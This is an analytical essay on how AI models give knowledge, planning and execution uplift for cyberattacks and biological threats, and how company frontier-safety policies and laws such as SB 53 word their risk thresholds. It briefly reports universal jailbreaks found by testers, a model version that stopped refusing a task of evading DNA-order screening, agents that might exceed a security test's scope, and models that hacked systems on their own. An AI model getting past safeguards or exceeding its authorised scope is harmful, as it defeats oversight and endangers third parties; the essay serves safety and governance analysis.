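Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises two years of AISI's work up to December 2025. The institute's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, but the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

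AISI later found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. The same jailbreak therefore bypassed safeguards on both answers and actions. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that experts needed six hours to develop it, and that a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that OpenAI's fix worked. A novice would probably need longer to develop a jailbreak, but could use one that an expert had shared.

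For biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why it matters to test each layer separately. One of its benchmarks asks an agent to evade the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio ran it on several versions of the same model:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
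| All production safeguards on | 100% |

Earlier models had refused every such request even without classifiers. Testing only the finished product would have missed the change, because the classifiers blocked everything. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, before the public release on 17 November, and OpenAI supplied the updated version.

The missing refusals would have mattered if the classifiers were no longer blocking requests. SecureBio points out that a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, or that the provider might switch them off for trusted users. Missing refusals can also let more harmful requests through while the classifiers are working. Suppose, with invented figures, that each layer misses 10% of harmful requests and that the two fail independently. Together they miss 1%, but without refusals the classifiers alone miss 10%. The model was also capable of the task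 it failed to refuse, scoring 69.8% with all its biological safeguards removed.

The 100% result covers only one benchmark. Its requests may be easier to recognise than those of an attacker who disguises their purpose or asks for one part at a time.

### Verified access and the cost to defenders

Most of what an intruder asks about computer security is also useful to the people who protect networks. When a model refuses Marlow's junior tester, she works more slowly or leaves part of the network untested. Refusals slowed down half of the AI users in RAND's trial. An intruder with an open-weight model doesn't have this problem. Strict refusals can therefore hinder defenders more than attackers if the model adds little to what attackers can get elsewhere.

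One answer is to relax the safeguards for users who have been checked. OpenAI's Daybreak programme does this at two levels of access. The Next Web reports that Daybreak Blue offers general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for work such as finding weaknesses, reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity, to be used in authorised research and security testing. One of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber, refuses fewer higher-risk requests that have both defensive and offensive uses.

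This kind of access can distinguish between two people who send identical requests, which no classifier can do. But it concentrates risk in the approved accounts, because anyone who steals one gets a more helpful model than the public does. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, approval for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore covers only a specific field and use, and OpenAI keeps monitoring approved users and restricting the most dangerous help. Another safeguard is to train the model to respect the limits of a security test. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November 2026, describes a model for security researchers that is meant to stay within the scope they set. This training helps when an agent would otherwise exceed the scope, but not when a user lies about it.

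The tighter limits make work harder for defenders without special access. According to Infobae, OpenAI accepts that its restrictions on GPT-6.2 hinder some legitimate research into software weaknesses, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work. OpenAI also warns that its checks may interrupt tasks that don't appear related to cybersecurity, or agents that have been running for a long time. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through the company's API stops.

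At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to offer reduced cyber refusals only to the smaller group with separate approval for Daybreak Red. A small group is easier to check and monitor, but it leaves out many of the organisations that most need help. Marlow Freight, a haulage firm, might be one of them because it has no security team to apply for access.

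## How risk thresholds in company policy and law treat the three kinds

The wording of a capability threshold affects what developers test. The natural test is a study of people using the model if the threshold refers to assistance, or an agent working alone if it refers to automation.

Most thresholds began as voluntary company policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published policies. The three policies compared here are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

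Legislators have since written their own thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, and both laws define the catastrophes it must address. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

### The thresholds side by side

| Source | Threshold | Wording | Kind of uplift covered |
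|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Mainly knowledge and planning |
| OpenAI | Biology, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a new threat, or completing "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" without a human | Knowledge and planning for experts, or execution |
| OpenAI | Cyber, High | "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses | Execution |
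| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies", or exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without a human | Planning and execution |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, level 1 | "uplift in reference scenarios" for actors with low to medium resources | Any |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber, level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | Any |
| Anthropic | CB-1 and CB-2 | "significantly help" people to make and use weapons | Any |
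| SB 53 | Weapons | "expert-level assistance" | Mainly knowledge and planning |
| SB 53 | Cyberattacks | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Execution |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Crimes by an AI model | "no meaningful human intervention" | Execution |
| EU Code | Weapons and cyberattacks | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Any |

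The last column is based only on the wording of the thresholds. "Assistance" normally suggests advice, but a developer could reasonably count an agent that does part of the work as assisting its user. It would be harder to read "automating" as covering a model that only explains.

### Different lines for biology and cyber at OpenAI

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. Version 2, from April 2025, has two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development.

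In biology, OpenAI sets the High threshold at helping novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) to create known biological or chemical threats. Carrying out the work without any human is a criterion only at the Critical threshold, whereas in cybersecurity, automating whole operations is enough for High.

OpenAI describes a different danger for each of its two High thresholds. In biology, more people could become able to carry out an attack. In cybersecurity, existing kinds of attack could increase in volume because labour no longer limits them. The cybersecurity concern fits the evidence on bottlenecks, since much knowledge about hacking is already public and skilled labour is expensive.

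A single level of the biological thresholds covers a wide range of execution uplift. Suppose an automated system completed 95% of a laboratory project and a novice only loaded samples and replaced supplies. If this enabled the novice to create a known threat, the system would reach High. It wouldn't meet the unaided-production condition for Critical, because a human still took part. The human's share of the work could therefore fall from nearly all to almost none without the system crossing another threshold.

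The cyber wording has the opposite weakness. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by" the two kinds of automation in the table. Read literally, "including by" makes automation only an example, so a model whose advice removed a bottleneck could also reach High. But testers have only these two examples to work from, and neither describes a model that gives advice.

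OpenAI also lists "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This is close to execution uplift across all domains. OpenAI treats it as a research category with no High or Critical level of its own. If a model is High or Critical in another category, the company requires a report on safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully.

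*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises version 2 for its more sensible structure but expresses moderate concern about its thresholds, especially in cybersecurity. It also objects that the framework is a weak commitment because the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance. This matters for all three kinds of uplift, because even if a precise threshold makes clear when a developer should act, the public can't tell how well the resulting safeguards have to work.

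### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only High.

Part of the evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments directed by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and combined them into a complete attack on each.

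These results support the condition about exploiting unknown flaws better than the condition about devising a new attack strategy. Even for the first condition, OpenAI had to extrapolate, because its threshold requires flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems and the announcement describes only a few systems. Version 2 allows this kind of overall judgement. The extrapolation seems reasonable, because designating a model too late may leave it without adequate protection, while designating it too early mainly wastes time and money. AISI's later Zero Energy results, in which agents received only an objective, are closer to a test of whether a model can devise a new attack strategy.

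Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of models at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the designation came first. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls while it held back larger runs. It restarted its largest paused run on 28 August, four days before the designation.

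OpenAI described the two dangers its safeguards had to cover, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, and concluded that Astra's protections were sufficient for release. It did not publish a general Critical standard that outsiders could use to check this conclusion, so whether it satisfied the instruction depends on what counts as specifying a standard.

On 18 August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve our Preparedness Framework" so that safeguards would cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, showed that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices.

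OpenAI's published thresholds date from April 2025, and no new version appears to have come out by late November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews at each stage from training to release and mentions safety cases as a new process. OpenAI has therefore changed much of its practice since it published the thresholds.

The cyber thresholds have meanwhile become much less useful for distinguishing between models. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that GPT-6 Cyber also reached Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reached Critical too, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. There is no level above Critical, so a later model could be far more dangerous and receive the same rating. The biology ratings can still distinguish a more dangerous model, because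 both GPT-6.2 models are rated High, which is below Critical.

### Google DeepMind's move from kinds of help to amounts of harm

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, came closest to separating the kinds of uplift. It had two cyber levels, enablement and autonomy. A model reached the enablement level if it could help an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure. It reached the autonomy level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security.

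Marlow Freight, which has no security team, is the kind of target described in the autonomy level. An agent could break into hundreds of firms like it without being able to help anyone disable a power grid. Under the 2024 framework, that agent would have crossed the autonomy threshold but not the other one, so Google DeepMind would have known what to protect against.

Version 2.0, from February 2025, kept an autonomy level but defined the assistance level by cost reduction. A model reached the assistance level if it made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper, whatever kind of help it gave. In version 3.0, from September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest measures.

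By version 3.1, published in April 2026, only one cyber level remained. A model reaches it if it provides enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". The CBRN level is worded similarly but refers to actors with low to medium resources. Neither level depends on whether the model explains, plans or acts.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which trigger a proportionate response at a lower level of danger. The CBRN level covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Cybersecurity has no tracked level. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the GovAI team, welcomes the earlier warning but criticises the framework for not explaining the difference between significant and severe. Only that difference separates the tracked CBRN level from the critical one, so it determines which response applies.

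A threshold based on expected harm avoids arguments about whether, for example, a script counts as knowledge or execution. But it is harder to test, because a laboratory trial or a cyber range can inform only part of the estimate.

Google DeepMind deals with this partly through alert thresholds, which use test results and expert assessments to warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. The framework doesn't set separate alerts for answers, plans and actions, although it would allow them.

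### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain these weapons and use them. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes, and better-resourced attackers with access to expertise.

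CB-1 and CB-2 differ in the attacker and the weapon they cover. Any significant help would count, whether it is an answer, a plan or an agent's work, although Anthropic designed its ASL-3 safeguards mainly against long projects. Because the wording is broad, a model can meet the threshold even if its help takes an unexpected form. But evaluators who agree on everything a model can do could still disagree about whether its help is significant.

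The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy had no comparable threshold for cyberattacks. This left a large gap in its coverage of execution uplift, because agents have advanced furthest in computer intrusion. Anthropic does have cyber safeguards, but without a threshold, nobody outside the company can say in advance what result would make it add more.

### The baseline built into a threshold

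A threshold for uplift also needs a baseline. OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Both choices keep the baseline from rising each time a developer releases a new chatbot.

The new model gave Marlow's junior tester 25 percentage points of uplift over a fixed baseline, a search engine, but only seven over last year's chatbot. If the threshold were 20 points, only the fixed baseline would show that the model had crossed it.

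If the baseline moves, a series of small releases could greatly increase the danger without any one of them crossing the threshold. A developer using a fixed baseline, however, may have to restrict a model even though a competitor already offers the same help. Both companies allow for this later, when they decide how strong the safeguards must be.

When choosing safeguards, Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well they are protected. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. Under these policies, whether a model reaches a threshold depends on what it can do, but the safeguards it needs also depend on the rest of the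 market.

### SB 53 and the human who directs the attack

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways listed in the law.

For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, expert-level assistance from the model in making or releasing the weapon is enough. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and the same is true of conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A model that escapes the control of its developer or user is covered separately.

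To see what this leaves out, suppose that an attacker targets Marlow Freight and 1,999 other haulage firms, with an average loss of $750,000 each. The total damage is $1.5 billion. The attacker could use the same model in different ways:

- She gives an agent the list of firms and goes to bed. The agent does everything else, so the attack meets the condition.
- She stays at her desk, reads the agent's reports and decides which network it should enter next. This looks like meaningful supervision, so the attack probably falls outside the definition.
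- She asks the model for a plan and types every command herself. The model hasn't carried out the attack at all, so this falls outside too.

An attacker who supervises the crime more closely moves it out of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, even though the victims lose the same amount. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign shows that this is a practical problem, because it would be hard to argue that the humans who directed it exercised no meaningful supervision.

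A reasonable defence of the wording is that ordinary criminal law already applies to a person who directs an attack. Programmers and criminals use many of the same tools, so a broader clause could make developers liable for almost any coding assistant. On this view, autonomous attacks are the new danger, and an AI law should concentrate on them.

Testing also narrows the gap, because a developer that tests agents for autonomous attacks should notice most of the capability needed for supervised ones. An agent that can attack 2,000 firms under supervision can probably do so unsupervised, since the attacker could approve every request it makes.

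That reasoning doesn't extend to planning uplift. A model with no tools can't carry out an attack alone, yet its plan might help a skilled team cause just as much damage. The gap also affects reporting after an attack, because the law requires developers to report harm that results from a catastrophic risk, and harm from a supervised attack might not qualify.

The weapons clause probably covers execution as well as advice, since an agent that ordered materials and ran equipment would presumably be assisting in the creation of a weapon. But "expert-level" suggests that the help must also meet a standard of quality. A model could give advice that was merely competent but still got a beginner past the stage where most beginners fail. That would be a large uplift, and it is unclear whether the clause would cover it.

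### New York and the European Union

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, had a higher casualty threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, with the same $1 billion alternative. Harm from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon counted if a developer's model had caused or materially enabled it, even without expert-level help. Other crimes counted only if the model acted without meaningful human intervention, so a cyberattack that a person directed raised the same difficulty as in California. Amendments in 2026 brought the law's definitions close to California's.

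The EU Code is broader. It covers risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks, whether the model lowers the barriers for attackers or increases the impact they can achieve. Its examples include automated discovery of weaknesses, operational use and the scaling of attacks, so all three versions of the attack on the haulage firms could fall within it. The Code uses almost the same wording for CBRN weapons.

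However, the Code leaves developers to set the levels at which a risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how the distinction between assistance and automation can return when they do so. The company published it in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. OpenAI's announcement (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of the company's approach.

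The document has three tiers for cyberattacks. In Tier 1, a model gives help equivalent to public resources, or "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods. Examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that helps a campaign stay undetected for longer. Tier 2 begins when the model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole operations. Tier 3 closely matches Critical in the Preparedness Framework.

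A human-directed campaign with a good AI adviser could therefore fall into the lowest tier even if it did a lot of damage. OpenAI might still restrict such use, since it bases its decisions on the remaining risk as well as the tier. But advice clearly reaches Tier 2 only if it scales up an attacker's operations in a way that resembles automation.

The CBRN tiers follow the three kinds of uplift more closely. Tier 1 examples include collecting public information and giving step-by-step procedures. Tier 2 examples include help like that from direct contact with an expert, tailored to the context and good enough for troubleshooting. Tier 3 includes a system that carries out every stage from design to deployment by itself. The match may not be exact, because a model that gives a procedure "with specific parameters" in Tier 1 may already be doing some planning. A developer could still use these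 examples to decide which tests to run.

OpenAI's summary also differs slightly from California's SB 53, because it refers to more than 50 fatalities while the law also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 200 would meet the law's number but not the summary's. OpenAI may still intend to cover such an attack, since it introduces its figure with "including".

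### The exclusion for public information

SB 53 excludes risks from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This gives the law a baseline like the one in an uplift study.

The source must be something other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse its model's answers by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same ones. As with the companies' fixed baselines, the comparison is with a world in which AI doesn't supply the information.

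The exclusion affects knowledge uplift most. If Marlow's tester asks what an error message means and the model repeats the manufacturer's manual, the answer is clearly public. Planning is less clear, because each fact behind her five-day plan might be public, but no public source would put them in the right order for her deadline.

A developer could argue that a plan made entirely of public facts is still public information. The words "in a substantially similar form" count against this argument, since facts scattered over a hundred documents are not in the form of a plan. A court or regulator would have to decide how much selection and adaptation it takes before a plan is no longer substantially similar to its public sources. This matters because some of the uplift researchers have measured seems to come from finding and selecting public material.

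Execution falls outside the exclusion for the simpler reason that it is an action rather than information. When an agent copies a file from Marlow's server, the exclusion doesn't cover the intrusion, even if the commands it used appear in every textbook on the subject.

### How a knowledge test can miss an execution threshold

Suppose a developer tests each new model with 100 questions, each about one step of an intrusion. Its policy is to add cyber safeguards if the score rises by at least ten points. The old model answered 93 questions correctly and the new one answers 99, so the developer releases the new model with the old safeguards.

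Suppose that breaking into Marlow's network takes 40 steps in a row, that one failure ends the attempt, and that each model performs a step as reliably as it answers questions about that step. The old model would succeed in about 5% of attempts (0.93⁴⁰), and the new one in about 67% (0.99⁴⁰). If the policy had also required safeguards once an agent could complete half of its attempts on such a network, the new model would have crossed that threshold.

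The ten-point rule could not have detected this, because a model that starts at 93 has only seven points left to gain. A trial with human participants might also have missed it. If the junior tester had used the new model only as a chatbot, she would have received slightly better answers but still had to type every command herself.

A knowledge test is even worse at detecting added risk when the developer changes the product but not the model. Connecting the new model to a command line leaves its score at 99 but raises the chance of an unaided break-in from zero to 67%. OpenAI requires a new assessment when significant new features make its earlier reports inapplicable, but this helps only if the new assessment tests what the features allow the model to do.

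Testing only execution would cause the opposite mistake in biology. A model without control of laboratory equipment would complete no experiments, but it might still give a trained biologist the one answer she lacked.

### Writing thresholds by kind, outcome or actor

Separate thresholds for each kind of uplift would match the evidence developers can collect. They can test knowledge uplift with questions, planning uplift with human trials that include setbacks, and execution uplift with agents on a practice network. Developers could also use the results to decide whether to strengthen the screening of single answers, the monitoring of accounts or the systems that stop an agent.

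The main objection to separate thresholds for knowledge, planning and execution is that capable agents supply all three at once, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did. A developer might run three sets of tests on such an agent only to find that it had crossed every threshold. Separate thresholds can also lead to disputes over borderline cases, such as a script that a model writes and a human runs.

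This objection is strong for frontier models in cybersecurity, where software can perform nearly every step. It is weaker in biology, where people still do most of the laboratory work, and for products that offer a model without tools. It is also weaker for developers behind the frontier, whose models may cross the thresholds at different times. A rule for many companies and several domains can't rely on the three kinds always arriving together.

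Thresholds based on outcomes come closest to what the public cares about. They would treat an attack the same way whether the human or the agent made the decisions. But the estimates they rely on are uncertain. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, the upper end of the 90% range for annual risk with AI was more than 80 times the lower end. With a range that wide, a company could choose assumptions that put its AI model on either side of almost any threshold.

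Thresholds that specify who is being helped make testing easier, because a developer can recruit novices and measure how they do. They also account for differences between actors, since the same answer may be useless to one person and decisive for another. But agents make the actor's own skill less important. If an agent does all the work on Marlow's network, a junior and a senior tester may get nearly the same result. Testing against a threshold for help to novices would then measure little more than the agent's own ability.

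OpenAI has also proposed thresholds based on general capability. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a plan for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive level. One measure would be perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The proposal mainly concerns human control of superintelligence.

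With a general measure, a developer can't miss a dangerous ability by testing the wrong narrow skill. But perplexity describes only the model, not the product around it. The model in the Marlow example would have the same perplexity before and after the developer gave it a command line, so this threshold would not detect the change either.

The better approach is to combine the wordings. An outcome can set the standard that safeguards have to meet, and an actor and baseline can define whose success counts. Each kind of uplift can then have its own alert threshold, and passing any one would require the developer to assess the model more closely. Google DeepMind already has part of this structure in its harm-based levels and alert thresholds. It would still need to publish separate thresholds for answers, plans and actions, and commit to running the tests for each whenever it gives a model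 new tools.
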